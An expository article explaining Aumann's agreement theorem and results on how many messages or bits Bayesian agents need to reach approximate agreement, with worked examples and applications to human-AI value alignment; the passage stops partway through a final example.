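# How many messages a human and an AI must exchange before their values agree

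## Aumann's agreement theorem and why it is applied to AI values

Aumann's agreement theorem, which Robert Aumann published in 1976, is a result in game theory about disagreement between rational people. Suppose two people start with the same probabilities and then learn different things. Aumann proved that if their opinions on some question are common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's opinion, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on, then those opinions must be equal, even if neither person knows what evidence the other has.

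That result establishes where such people end up, but not how long they have to talk first. In *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked how many messages they need. In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025), Aran Nayebi asked the same about a person and an AI system that have to agree on what the person wants. This question belongs to AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to act on human intentions and values. It is attractive because the answer is the number of messages or bits needed for a given level of agreement. That number means little without the definitions behind it, which an example with four playing cards can introduce.

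### Two people and four cards

Someone shuffles four cards, numbered 1 to 4, and draws one. Cards 1 and 4 are red; cards 2 and 3 are black. Alice finds out whether the card is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4). Bob finds out only whether it is the 4. Both want to know how likely it is that the card is red. Suppose that the card is in fact the 1. (The example comes from Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), which has Greek letters where these are cards.)

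Each card is a *state*, one complete way things could be, and the four together are the *state space*, whose size is D = 4. An agent's *prior* is the set of probabilities it assigns before taking its own information into account. Alice and Bob both give each card 1/4, so they have a *common prior*. Each agent also has an *information partition*, which divides the cards into cells, groups of cards that the agent cannot tell apart. Alice's cells are {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and Bob's are {1, 2, 3} and {4}. With the 1 on the table, Alice knows she is in {1, 2}, where one card of two is red, so her *posterior*, her probability after learning this, is 1/2. Bob is in {1, 2, 3}, and his posterior is 1/3.

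Aaronson lets the agents go beyond yes-or-no questions and estimate the expected value of any function f that gives each state a number from 0 to 1. Estimating the probability that a card is red is the special case where f is 1 for red cards and 0 for black ones. When the theorem is applied to alignment, f measures how good each state is.

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob each know what kind of thing the other has found out, but not the answer the other got. Aumann argued that this assumption does not limit the theorem, because a full description of a state already includes who learns what in it. Aaronson points out that without it the agents could not talk usefully, since a listener could not work out which states fit a given message.

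### Knowing an opinion and having common knowledge of it

Alice can work out Bob's probability, because she knows the card is 1 or 2 and Bob would say 1/3 in either case. Bob can work out hers too, because she would say 1/2 whatever the card is. So each knows the other's probability, and the two differ even though neither has made a mistake.

Aumann's theorem requires the two opinions to be *common knowledge*, so this example does not contradict it. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Here, Bob cannot rule out that the card is the 3. If it were, Alice would know only that it was the 3 or the 4, and she could not tell whether Bob gave red a probability of 1/3 or had seen the 4 and was certain of red. So Bob does not know that Alice knows his opinion. *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems*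 (Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian, 2026) traces the informal idea of common knowledge to the philosopher David Lewis.

Aumann replaced the infinite chain of "Alice knows that Bob knows that..." with a procedure that stops. It starts with the cell Alice is in, adds every cell of Bob's that overlaps it, then adds every cell of Alice's that overlaps those, and continues until nothing new comes in. A fact is common knowledge exactly when it holds at every state in the resulting set, P. In the card example, the set grows from {1, 2} to {1, 2, 3} to all four cards. Alice's opinion is common knowledge because it is 1/2 on all four cards, but Bob's isn't, because it is 1/3 on three of them and 1 on the fourth.

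### The theorem and why it holds

Aumann's theorem is that if two agents have a common prior, and it is common knowledge at the true state that their posteriors for an event A are q₁ and q₂ respectively, then q₁ = q₂.

The proof takes a few lines. The set P consists of whole cells of Alice's partition. Since her opinion is common knowledge, it is q₁ in every one of those cells, which means that A takes up the same share q₁ of each. Put the cells together and the share stays the same:

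p(A ∩ P) = q₁ · p(P).

P also consists of whole cells of Bob's partition, so the same argument gives p(A ∩ P) = q₂ · p(P). Both opinions therefore equal the probability of A given P, so they must be the same.

The card example shows why the argument needs common knowledge. P is all four cards, half of which are red, so Alice's opinion of 1/2 matches the proportion in P. Bob's opinion is 1/3 with probability 3/4 and 1 with probability 1/4, so it equals 1/2 only on average. That average over the possible cards does not constrain his opinion about the card he actually faced.

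Aumann wrote that he published the observation "with some diffidence", since he considered it trivial once the framework is in place. In *Rational Dialogues* (2023), John Geanakoplos and Herakles Polemarchakis recall that when they were students in the summer of 1977, neither they nor their adviser, the economist Kenneth Arrow, could believe the paper. Aumann also noticed that people who respect each other's opinions still disagree heartily. He took this as possible evidence against common priors, but not conclusive evidence, because people may also suspect each other of systematic errors in reasoning.

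Pawlowitsch and colleagues prove versions of the theorem for agents whose opinions are only close to common knowledge. These agents may still disagree, but the size of their disagreement has a limit that depends on how far they are from common knowledge.

### Talking until the opinions meet

Opinions become common knowledge mostly when people state them, usually more than once. Aumann sketched a case with a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely beforehand. Two people toss it in private, and neither knows how many tosses the other had. One sees three heads and a tail and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3. The other sees one head and three tails and puts it at 1/3. A single toss landing heads would also have given 2/3, so neither can tell how much evidence the other's estimate is based on, and one exchange may not be enough to make their opinions common knowledge.

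Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, studied what happens if they simply keep going. One agent announces a current probability, the other takes it into account and announces one in return, and so on. They give no reasons and show no evidence. The listener's rule is to drop every state at which the speaker would have announced a different number. With the cards, and with Alice speaking first, the conversation runs like this:

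| Message | Announcement | Alice's partition afterwards | Bob's partition afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | | {1, 2} {3, 4} | {1, 2, 3} {4} |
| 1 | Alice: 1/2 | {1, 2} {3, 4} | {1, 2, 3} {4} |
| 2 | Bob: 1/3 | {1, 2} {3} {4} | {1, 2, 3} {4} |
| 3 | Alice: 1/2 | {1, 2} {3} {4} | {1, 2} {3} {4} |
| 4 | Bob: 1/2 | {1, 2} {3} {4} | {1, 2} {3} {4} |

Message 1 changes nothing, because Alice would have said 1/2 on any card. In message 2, Bob makes it public that the card is not the 4. Alice already knew that, but if the card were high, she would now know it was the 3, which is black, and would say 0. So when she says 1/2 again in message 3, Bob can rule out the 3, and his opinion moves to 1/2. They agree after three messages, and the fourth only confirms it. If Bob had gone first, two messages would have been enough.

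Bob moves all the way to Alice's opinion, and Alice keeps hers. Each treats the other's opinion as evidence about what the other has seen, rather than haggling towards a number in the middle. The decisive evidence here is that Alice repeats her opinion.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that the conversation always ends in agreement if there are finitely many cells. A message that changes anything splits some cell of the listener's partition, though not necessarily the cell the listener is in, as message 2 shows. Cells never merge, because the agents forget nothing. A partition of D states has at most D cells, so fewer than 2D messages can change anything across the two partitions. Once two consecutive messages, one from each agent, split no cells, both agents will repeat themselves forever. Their opinions are then common knowledge, so they are equal by Aumann's theorem.

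The two may show no sign of converging until they agree. For any number n, the 1982 paper gives a case in which they repeat the same conflicting opinions for n − 1 steps and agree at step n. *Rational Dialogues* contains a short example, in which the first speaker says 3/4 every time, while the second answers 1/4 twice and then switches to 3/4. Each repetition gives the listener information, though an onlooker would take it for stubbornness until the final message. In some states the speaker would by then have been certain and said 0 or 1, so repeating the old number rules those states out. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis also prove that *any* finite sequence of opinions could be the start of a rational conversation, so long as the other party agrees at once whenever somebody announces 0 or 1. A third party who has only the transcript therefore can't tell whether agreement is near.

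### Messages, rounds and bits

A *message* is one report by one agent, and a *round* is one turn of the exchange. The two counts are equal when two agents alternate, but not when many agents report in the same round. A *bit* is the information in one yes-or-no answer, and a message may carry many bits or none. Alice's first 1/2 carried none. Bob's 1/3 carried one, since he could otherwise only have said 1, and Alice's second 1/2 carried one, since she might have said 0. The four messages therefore carried two bits in total. In general, an announced probability can be any number from 0 to 1, and writing it out exactly may take infinitely many bits, so even a short exchange of messages can involve a lot of communication.

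In 1979, Andrew Yao introduced the theory of communication complexity, which counts the bits that parties exchange. *Multiparty Equality Function Computation in Networks with Point-to-Point Links* (2010) recounts his original problem, in which two separated parties each hold one input and must jointly compute something that depends on both. *Infinite Communication Complexity and KW Games* (2026) gives the standard definition. A protocol is a tree, and at each fork one party sends a bit that decides which branch they take. The *communication complexity* of a task is the smallest number of bits that a protocol for it can have on its longest path.

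An *upper bound* on the communication required means that some protocol needs no more than that amount, and one proves it by giving such a protocol. A *lower bound* means that no protocol can use less. It is usually harder to prove because it has to hold against "every algorithm, even fiendishly clever ones", as Tim Roughgarden writes in *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015).

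The card example is small enough to get both. Suppose Alice and Bob must agree exactly on the probability of red, whatever the card. Two bits are enough, because once Alice sends "low" or "high" and Bob sends "4" or "not 4", they have the same information. One bit is not enough, because its sender learns nothing from sending it. If Alice sends it and the card is the 3, her probability stays at 1/2, while Bob's is 0 if her bit was informative and 1/3 if it wasn't. If Bob sends it, his probability stays at 1/3 on every card but the 4, and Alice's is never 1/3. The communication complexity is therefore exactly two bits.

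It fails in the worst case, but for the card actually drawn, the 1, a single "low" from Alice would have brought Bob's estimate to 1/2. A worst-case lower bound shows that every protocol has trouble with some situation, but not how common such situations are.

Researchers mostly state bounds up to constant factors, with O(…) for an upper bound and Ω(…) for a lower one. They sometimes use different units for the two, which then have to be converted before they can be compared. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) gives lower bounds in bits, so that they hold however much information a protocol puts in each message, and upper bounds in messages, because some of the protocols send exact real numbers.

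### Why alignment researchers took this up

A person and an AI are in much the same position as Alice and Bob, because each knows things the other does not about what would be a good outcome. Natalie Collina, Surbhi Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, describe a doctor who works with a predictive model. The model has learned from far more patients than the doctor will ever see, but the doctor knows things that are hard to enter as data, such as how a patient reacts to touch. The human's time and attention would run out long before the two could exchange everything they know, which is why Mark Bedaywi, Scott Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening*, look for a good decision after a "short and cognitively manageable interaction". Nayebi makes the link to values explicit with a human called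 Alice and a robot called Rob, who have different partitions and must come to agree on the expected value of an objective f. Earlier formal work modelled a robot that is rewarded by a human's standards but does not know them at first. According to Nayebi, that work left open how much coordination the two would need. Nayebi's setup assumes that there is one f for both of them to estimate, as there is one colour for each card.

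## How long two agents with the same prior must talk

The argument that Alice and Bob must eventually agree also shows that they will do so in fewer than 2D messages, where D is the number of possible states. This limit is of little use outside small examples such as a card game, because D grows so quickly. If each of them knows ten yes-or-no facts that the other does not, there are about a million states, and every further fact doubles that number. They could instead tell each other everything they know, but the more they know, the longer that conversation would be.

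Aaronson (2004), in *The Communication Cost of Agreement*, recalls expecting to prove a conjecture that turned out to be false: that in some cases two people would have to exchange nearly all the bits they hold, even to agree approximately. If true, it would have explained why honest and rational people go on disagreeing.

### A limit that ignores how much the agents know

Alice and Bob *(ε, δ)-agree* when their expected values of f differ by at most ε, except with probability at most δ. Aaronson proved that if they have a common prior and take turns announcing their current expectations, they get there after at most

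1/(δε²) messages.

This formula does not include the number of states or the number of bits the agents hold. The limit is 1,000 messages when ε = δ = 0.1 and 1,000,000 when ε = δ = 0.01. Halving δ doubles the limit, and halving ε quadruples it.

Aaronson considers approximate agreement more fundamental than exact agreement, and gives the example of the probability that unchecked global warming will raise sea levels by at least 30 centimetres by 2100. If any two people could bring their estimates within 1/4 of each other, with probability 3/4, after an hour's conversation, the world would be very different. For those tolerances the limit is 64 messages, or about one a minute.

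δ is a probability under the agents' shared prior, so the theorem covers what both agents expect when they start talking, and agreement may take far longer in some states. Aaronson conjectured that for some functions, any protocol that brings the agents within ε on *every* state must use a number of bits proportional to n, the number of bits each agent holds. Exact agreement takes 2n bits in the worst case, because each agent has to send all of its bits.

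### Why the disagreement runs out

The proof starts from the fact that a Bayesian cannot foresee which way its opinion will move. If Alice expects to be at 60% after hearing from Bob, she should be at 60% already. Her present expectation therefore equals what she expects her later expectation to be. In *An Evening With The Philosophical Muser #9*, Aaronson compared this to the stock market, where a share's price would already have gone up if traders could reliably predict that it would.

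A similar rule, which Aaronson credits to the economist Robin Hanson, connects the two agents. Suppose Alice announces the number a, and Bob takes it into account and moves to b. Consider all the states in which Alice would have announced a. Bob now knows that the true state is among them, so his cells divide up exactly that group, and the average of b over the group is a. It follows that the average of a·b over the whole prior equals the average of a². Expanding (b − a)² then gives

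average of b² = average of a² + average of (b − a)².

So each message raises the average square by the average squared gap between the speaker's number and the listener's new one. If that gap is larger than ε with probability at least δ, the rise is more than δε². The same holds when Bob announces b and Alice updates her number. Expectations of f lie between 0 and 1, so their average square cannot exceed 1, and at most 1/(δε²) such steps can occur.

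In the card game, the average square of the opinions rises and then levels off. Alice's opening opinion is 1/2 on every card, so the average square is 1/4. After her first message, Bob's opinion is 1/3 on three cards and 1 on the fourth, which raises the average to 1/3. After his reply, Alice's opinion is 1/2 on two cards, 0 on card 3 and 1 on card 4, which raises it to 3/8. After her second message, Bob's average square is also 3/8. Because the average has stopped rising, their opinions now match on every card.

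Aaronson also gives a more intuitive explanation. To an onlooker, the announced opinions follow a random walk that must stay between 0 and 1, with steps of about ε for as long as the disagreement lasts. A walk with steps of that size typically reaches 0 or 1 after about 1/ε² steps.

*False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2022) proves quick agreement by tracking a different quantity, the number of bits of uncertainty about the event that the announcements have removed. Each round with substantial disagreement removes more uncertainty, and a yes-or-no event starts with at most one bit. In both proofs, disagreement uses up a limited quantity, and the limit does not depend on how much the agents know.

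### How unlike human conversation this is

Suppose Bob puts the chance that someone will build useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5%, and Alice replies that she thinks it is 90%. A person in Bob's position might go up to 10% or 15% out of respect for a friend's judgment. Aaronson points out that in the model, Alice should expect Bob's new estimate to be 90% on average, though it may end up at 85% or 95% depending on what else he knows.

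That average covers all the states in which Alice would have said 90%, so it is the forecast of an onlooker who has heard her. Alice herself may know more. In the card game, for example, she already knows when she announces 1/2 that Bob will answer 1/3.

People do not argue this way, however. At best, two people who start at 20% and 80% inch towards each other, perhaps to 30% and 70%. A Bayesian who could foresee that shift would have made it at once. Aaronson told The Philosophical Muser that the only real conversations that come close are blackboard arguments about a mathematical conjecture, where five minutes later the two people may be arguing just as vehemently for each other's original positions. He said this "basically never happens" with politics or religion. The 1,000-message figure is therefore not an estimate of how long two actual people would need. Aaronson took the theorem to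 show that the amount of communication needed to reach agreement does not explain human disagreement, which makes the other assumptions more suspect, above all the common prior.

### Sending two bits instead of a number

Since an exact expectation may take infinitely many bits to send, Aaronson also gives a protocol with two-bit messages. It uses an imaginary onlooker, Charlie, who has the same prior as Alice and Bob and hears every message but has no information of his own. Alice and Bob know everything Charlie knows, so they can both calculate his expectation. On her turn, Alice sends "high" if her expectation is more than ε/4 above Charlie's, "low" if it is more than ε/4 below his, and "medium" otherwise. Bob does the same on his turn.

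In the earlier card game, with ε = 0.1, Charlie and Alice both start at 1/2, so Alice sends "medium". Bob is at 1/3 and sends "low". Charlie then rules out the 4 and moves to 1/3. Alice is now above him, so she sends "high". With the 3 she would have sent "low", so Bob rules out the 3 and moves to 1/2.

The proof again tracks the average square of each person's expectation, now for three people. If Alice's and Bob's expectations differ by more than ε, at least one of them differs from Charlie's by more than ε/2. When that person speaks, their message of "high" or "low" moves Charlie's expectation by more than ε/4. The gap may instead close before that person's turn, but then somebody's expectation must have moved, which also raises an average square.

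The number of messages is still of order 1/(δε²), but with a much larger constant. Aaronson's proof gives 3,072/(δε²), which is about three million messages for ε = δ = 0.1. Aaronson did not try to reduce the constant, so the true figure may be far smaller, but "order 1,000" does not mean a thousand short messages.

The agents also have to know when to stop. If Alice announces that she now agrees and wants to finish, her wish to finish gives Bob new information, which may move his estimate away from hers again. In the talk, Aaronson has them agree beforehand to stop at a random point among the first 1/(δε²) messages. This works because their estimates can differ by more than ε for only a small part of those messages. In *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021), both agents calculate the best stopping time in advance. They can do this because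 each knows the prior and what kind of information the other has learned.

### The slowest conversations

In the same talk, Aaronson remarked that about log(1/ε) steps are usually enough for "ordinary" functions. Getting close to 1/ε² steps takes a function designed for the purpose.

The one in Aaronson's 2005 paper gives Alice a list of random signs x₁, x₂, and so on, each +1 or −1, and gives Bob a list y₁, y₂, and so on. The function f is

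1/2 + 2ε(x₁ + x₁y₁ + y₁x₂ + x₂y₂ + …),

cut off at 0 and 1. At first Bob is at 1/2, while Alice, who knows x₁, is 2ε above or below that. Her announcement gives x₁ away, which would settle the matter, except that Bob can now work out the term x₁y₁, and this puts him 2ε away from her again. His reply gives away y₁, so Alice can work out y₁x₂, and so on. Each message resolves one disagreement and creates another of the same size, until the signs run out.

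For δ = 1/2, this forces the standard protocol, in which the agents announce their full expectations, to use at least on the order of 1/ε² divided by log(1/ε) messages. The upper limit for that protocol therefore grows at nearly the right rate as ε shrinks. But with ε = 0.01 and δ = 1/2, the construction has room for only about 13 signs on each side, or about 26 messages, while the upper limit is 20,000.

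Aaronson then argues that another protocol does better on the same function. In the *attenuated protocol*, Alice and Bob each send one message containing noisy copies of their first few signs. The first sign is almost clean, and the noise increases until the last is pure noise. This is meant to replace the one large gap left by stopping abruptly with many small gaps that mostly cancel. By Aaronson's calculation, the number of bits needed depends only on δ, however small ε is.

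However, the calculation replaces each noisy bit with its average effect, which ignores how the noise scatters the two estimates. With that scatter included, the average squared gap for this sum never falls below its starting value of 4ε². The claimed saving is therefore much less secure than the upper limit, whose proof does not have this flaw.

### What no protocol can avoid

The best lower bound Aaronson could prove for all protocols is of order log(1/ε) bits. In the example behind it, Alice and Bob each hold a whole number between 1 and 2ⁿ, and f is their sum, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Each bit from Alice at best halves the range in which her number could lie, so Bob needs about log₂(1/ε) bits to get his guess within ε. Alice needs about as many from Bob.

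The two kinds of bound are very far apart:

| Tolerances | Standard protocol, at most | Two-bit messages, at most | Any protocol, for the sum of two numbers, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = δ = 1/4 | 64 messages | about 197,000 messages | no bound |
| ε = δ = 0.1 | 1,000 messages | about 3.1 million messages | 2 bits from each agent |
| ε = δ = 0.01 | 1,000,000 messages | about 3.1 billion messages | 5 bits from each agent |

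Aaronson left open whether there is some function for which the agents must exchange on the order of 1/ε or 1/ε² bits, however they communicate. Agreement may therefore require far fewer bits than the upper limits.

### Why agreeing costs less than calculating

In ordinary communication complexity, Alice and Bob have to find the value of f at the true state. If each holds n bits and f takes a random value for each pair of inputs, they must exchange on the order of n bits even to get within 1/10 of the right value with high probability.

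Alice and Bob can agree about the same function without exchanging any messages. Alice knows her own bits but has to average over everything Bob might hold, and the average of so many random values is close to 1/2. Bob does the same, so both start with estimates of about 1/2, though neither knows anything useful about the actual value. Frongillo and colleagues describe Aaronson's goal as "agreement, not correctness".

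The number of messages needed to agree can be independent of n because the agents don't have to share every fact that affects f, as they would to calculate it. They only need to share enough that their remaining private knowledge no longer makes their estimates differ. A fact that matters only in combination with something the other agent knows may not change either estimate, in which case neither agent has to mention it. Agreement therefore doesn't guarantee that their estimate is accurate.

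### More than two agents

With more than two agents, agreement also depends on who can talk to whom. Rohit Parikh and Paul Krasucki proved that agents who pass their expectations around a network eventually agree if information can get from any agent to any other and every link stays in use. Aaronson later showed that order Nd²/(δε²) messages are enough for every pair among N agents to (ε, δ)-agree, where d is the network's diameter, the largest number of links that a message between two agents may have to cross.

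In Aaronson's *spanning-tree protocol*, one agent serves as the root. The agents repeatedly pass their expectations outward from the root along one tree of links and back inward along another. If two agents are ε apart and the route between them has up to 2d links, some pair of neighbours on the route must be at least ε/(2d) apart. The d² arises because this gap can be as small as ε/(2d), and the progress from a message grows with the square of the gap it closes.

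The layout of the network can matter more than the number of agents. Ten agents who all talk through one hub have d = 2, so Nd² is 40. Ten agents in a line have d = 9, so Nd² is 810. Both figures are for agents who send one message at a time, and Aaronson expects that sending many in parallel would improve the bound. Nayebi builds on the spanning-tree protocol to analyse groups of humans and AI systems that don't have a common prior.

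### Later bounds

Few people have worked on this since. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, surveys four kinds of constraint on Bayesian reasoning and calls limited communication the most neglected. The later results mostly extend Aaronson's bound to other kinds of agreement without changing its dependence on ε and δ.

Frongillo and colleagues change how the agents measure disagreement. If Alice puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a hundred and Bob at one in ten billion, their estimates differ by less than 0.01, so they practically agree by Aaronson's measure. But they disagree greatly by a measure based on ratios of probabilities, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Frongillo and colleagues adapt the two-bit protocol to a broad family of such measures, and the number of bits still does not depend on how much the agents know.

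Collina and colleagues get Aaronson's bound of 1/(δε²) messages from a weaker assumption than full Bayesian reasoning. They only require each party's predictions to be *calibrated*, so that about 70% of the things it calls 70% likely happen. This must hold even among the cases where the other party has just given a particular answer. Collina and colleagues' bound for two Bayesians who must agree on d quantities at once is 3d/(δε²) messages.

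Two agents can finish in far fewer messages if they only have to agree on what to *do*. Each announces the action that currently looks best, and they agree once each considers the other's choice to be within ε of the best. Two Bayesians agree within 3/(2δε) + 1 messages with probability 1 − δ. That is 151 messages for ε = δ = 0.1, and 15,001 for ε = δ = 0.01. The number is smaller because progress is measured by the usefulness of the suggested action, which rises in proportion to ε rather than ε². This is a weaker kind of agreement, since a doctor and a diagnostic model that settle on the same treatment may still have quite different estimates of the patient's chances.

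Agents who agree quickly in this way may also stop agreeing if they keep talking. Bedaywi and colleagues call an agreement on an action *lasting* if further exchanges would never change it. They construct cases in which a few bits would be enough for a good decision, but lasting agreement takes a number of steps proportional to the number of things each agent might have observed. With a million possible observations, Alice could send hers in 20 bits, but the agreement protocol might take about a million steps. Aaronson's bound is consistent with this, because it only guarantees that the agents agree at some point in the conversation.

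### Noisy channels

So far, every announcement has arrived exactly as sent. If the channel is noisy, the listener only roughly knows the speaker's opinion, and the opinions never quite become common knowledge.

Pawlowitsch and colleagues bound how far apart two agents' posteriors can be when those posteriors are only approximately common knowledge. They call a fact approximately common knowledge on a set of states if each agent can almost tell whether the true state is in the set, and the fact is true on almost all of the set. Each condition has its own tolerance. If both tolerances are 1%, the posteriors can differ by at most about three percentage points. If both are zero, the result is Aumann's theorem.

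A related measure, based on variances, applies when two agents keep announcing their posteriors through a noisy channel. If the noise in each announcement has variance at most v, then in the long run the average squared gap between their expectations of f is at most 2√(v · Var(f)), where Var(f) is the variance of f under the prior. This bound holds whatever the shape of the noise.

The guarantee weakens quickly as noise increases. If f lies between 0 and 1, its variance is at most 1/4. With noise of standard deviation 0.01, the average squared gap can then be as large as 0.01. That is a typical gap of 0.1, ten times the size of the noise. This is an upper limit, so the actual gap may well be smaller.

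The result describes where an endless exchange ends up, but gives no limit on the number of messages. Aaronson gives a limit for one special case, in which the agents round their expectations and add a small amount of noise with a known distribution, never more than ε/40. They then (ε, δ)-agree after at most 2/(δε²) messages, twice the limit without noise. Aaronson introduced the noise so that agents with limited computing power could simulate the conversation more easily.

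## Why agreeing is not the same as being right

Alice and Bob can agree without mentioning facts that would not change either estimate, but sometimes those facts would together have settled the question.

### Two coin flips

Alice and Bob each flip a fair coin in private. The function f is 1 if the flips differ and 0 if they match. If Alice has heads, f is 1 only when Bob has tails, so she puts its expected value at 1/2. She would also say 1/2 if she had tails, and Bob would say 1/2 with either flip. Their opinions are therefore equal and common knowledge before anyone speaks. They could repeat "1/2" forever without learning anything, yet if each sent one bit, "heads" or "tails", both would know f for certain. Agreement can therefore leave information unshared, a point that Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Prediction*, trace back to Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis's 1982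 paper.

*Accuracy* is a separate matter from agreement. It means that the estimates are close to what Alice and Bob would conclude if they pooled all their information. Frongillo and colleagues measure it by the average squared distance between an agent's estimate and the pooled one. With the coins, the pooled estimate is always 0 or 1, so this error is 1/4, the same as for somebody who has seen neither coin. (Even a pooled estimate can be wrong about the world, if all the evidence happens to be misleading.)

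A *good decision* does not always require an accurate estimate. If a doctor treats every patient whose risk is above 50%, an estimate of 60% leads to the same treatment as a pooled estimate of 90%. But if Alice and Bob have to bet on whether their coins match, they will win only half the time, when they could have won every time by pooling their information.

The average square of the estimates, which Aaronson used to bound the length of the conversation, also measures accuracy. It would reach its maximum if the agents pooled all their information, and the gap between its current value and that maximum equals an agent's average squared error. In the four-card game, the average square stopped at its maximum of 3/8, so Alice and Bob ended up accurate as well as in agreement. In the coin example, it starts at 1/4 and stays there, although pooling would raise it to 1/2. Talking never makes the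 estimates less accurate on average, but it can stop improving them long before the agents have shared all their useful information.

### When one agent's knowledge makes the other's less useful

The two coin flips are *complements*, because each is useless alone but together they settle the answer. Pieces of information are *substitutes* if having one makes the other less valuable. Two readings of the same thermometer are an extreme case, since the second adds nothing.

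Frongillo and colleagues prove that agreement brings accuracy under a condition they call *rectangle substitutes*. Learning Alice's information must reduce the average squared error of Bob's estimate by no more than it would reduce that of Charlie, the onlooker who knows only the messages. The same must hold with Alice and Bob swapped, and at every point that any conversation could reach. At each such point, the messages so far leave one set of possibilities for what Alice knows and another for what Bob knows, like the rows and columns of a rectangle. The coins violate the condition badly, because learning Alice's flip would reduce Bob's average squared error by 1/4 and would not reduce Charlie's at all.

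The proof is easiest to follow when Alice and Bob agree exactly, so that Bob knows Alice's estimate. If Charlie hears that estimate too, the rest of what Alice knows is useless to him, since it would only bring him to the same estimate. By the condition, the rest is useless to Bob as well, so his estimate is already what it would be if he knew everything Alice knows.

For approximate agreement, the proof divides the range from 0 to 1 into short intervals, placed so that the two estimates usually fall in the same one. Bob nearly always knows which interval Alice's estimate is in, and the same argument works with small errors. These errors add up, so the gap between the agents' estimates must be much smaller than the error they are aiming for. To bring the average squared error down to ε, Aaronson's two-bit protocol needs on the order of 1/ε³ bits. For a typical error of 0.1, ε is 0.01, and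 the proof requires a typical gap of about 0.00006 between the two estimates. Its upper bound for reaching that gap is a trillion messages. Under the same condition, a protocol designed for the purpose needs only on the order of log(1/ε) bits.

The rectangle substitutes condition also makes agreement stable, because both estimates are already close to the pooled estimate when they agree, and further messages can only bring them closer to it on average. If the condition fails slightly, the guaranteed accuracy gets worse by no more than the size of the failure.

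An ordinary case is two laboratory tests for the same disease that make unrelated mistakes. If a doctor already knows whether the patient is ill, one result doesn't help predict the other. Neyman explains that such tests always satisfy a version of the condition that measures error with logarithms of probabilities instead of squares. Tests for different subtypes of a disease, however, may complement each other.

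Neyman calls the condition strong because it has to hold on every rectangle, but also shows that it holds in more than a few contrived cases. Agreement can be accurate without it. Alice and Bob reached the pooled answer in the four-card game, which violates the condition because hearing "low" or "high" helps Bob work out the colour but doesn't help Charlie.

### When at least one agent could make a start alone

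Collina and colleagues get a guarantee from a weaker condition by requiring only that the agents predict as well as the best rule in a fixed family. Each rule in the family predicts from both agents' information, for example by taking a weighted sum of what the two observe. The best rule may be less accurate than the pooled estimate.

The *weak-learning condition* requires that whenever some rule in the joint family predicts better than a constant guess, some rule that uses only Alice's information, or only Bob's, must also beat the constant guess, though perhaps by much less. In the coin example, the rule "do the flips differ?" is always right, but neither flip alone helps, so a family that contains this rule fails the condition.

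Weighted sums of bounded size satisfy this condition, whatever the prior. Suppose a doctor and a diagnostic model each contribute points to a patient's risk score. If the total predicts illness better than the average rate does, at least one of them must have observations with some predictive value on their own.

Even for weighted sums, one prediction from each side is not enough. Collina and colleagues prove this using an example with the following structure. Suppose Bob has recorded a faint signal with a loud hum over it, while Alice has recorded only the hum. Her recording alone contains nothing about the signal, so her first prediction is the same whatever she hears. Subtracting her recording from his would recover the signal exactly, but nobody could do that from their first predictions alone. Once Bob announces a prediction, Alice's recording becomes useful, because among the cases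 in which he would have given that number, those with less hum have more signal. The example also violates rectangle substitutes, because Alice's recording is worth more to Bob than to Charlie.

When two Bayesians exchange K predictions, their average squared error exceeds that of the best weighted sum by at most an amount of order K^(−1/6). Halving this bound takes 64 times as many messages. The guarantee holds for every prior, including the one in the coin game, but it is useless there because the best weighted sum of the two flips is a constant 1/2, which Alice and Bob match without learning anything.

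### Agreeing at once on a bad action

Bedaywi and colleagues study the quality of decisions directly, in what they call a *communication game*. Alice and Bob each see one of n possible observations, and everyone knows how likely each pair of observations is. They exchange bits. Charlie, who sees only those bits, then picks one of m actions, and all three receive the same reward. Here, the game's communication complexity (CC) is the fewest bits a protocol needs to get the highest possible expected reward, even if that protocol is hard to find. Letting Alice or Bob choose the action instead would save at most about log₂ m bits.

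Suppose Alice and Bob only announce which action looks best to them. Each has a random number from 0 to 1,023, and Charlie must name the sum, starting again from 0 after 1,023. (With only the numbers 0 and 1, this is the coin game.) A correct answer earns 1 if it is 0 and slightly less otherwise. Whatever Alice's number is, every sum is equally likely to her, so the small bonus makes 0 her best guess. The same is true for Bob. They agree on 0 immediately and never change their minds, but 0 is correct in only 1 of 1,024 games on average.

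Alice and Bob could have sent their numbers using ten bits each, and Charlie would have been right every time. Bedaywi and colleagues use this construction to show that agents can agree immediately and still get a reward of at most 2^(−CC/2), even though a reward of nearly 1 was possible.

The problem gets worse with more agents. Suppose five agents each hold one random digit, and Charlie must give the last digit of each of the four sums of neighbouring digits. To an agent who knows only its own digit, all 10,000 possible answers are equally likely. A small bonus for one answer would again produce instant agreement, but that answer would be right on average only once in 10,000 games, even though sharing the five digits would have settled the question.

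### Lasting agreement

Two agents are in lasting agreement when, given their conversation so far, the same action would look best to both of them whatever each had observed. The agreement lasts because announcing that action again reveals nothing. Bedaywi and colleagues prove that, if rewards are never negative, two agents in lasting agreement get at least 2^(−CC/2) of the best possible expected reward, where CC is the number of bits the best protocol needs. If that protocol needs two bits, the agents get at least half, which is what Alice and Bob get when they bet on their coins. If it needs 20 bits, the guarantee is about a thousandth.

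A simple game shows why lasting agreement can take so long to reach. Alice and Bob have whole numbers from 1 to n that are either equal or one apart, and Charlie must decide which. Each equal pair is, say, 1.5 times as likely as each unequal pair. An agent with a number from 2 to n − 1 has two unequal possibilities and one equal one, so the chance that the numbers are equal is 43%, and "different" looks like the better answer. An agent with 1 or n has only one unequal possibility, which raises the chance to 60%, so "equal" looks better.

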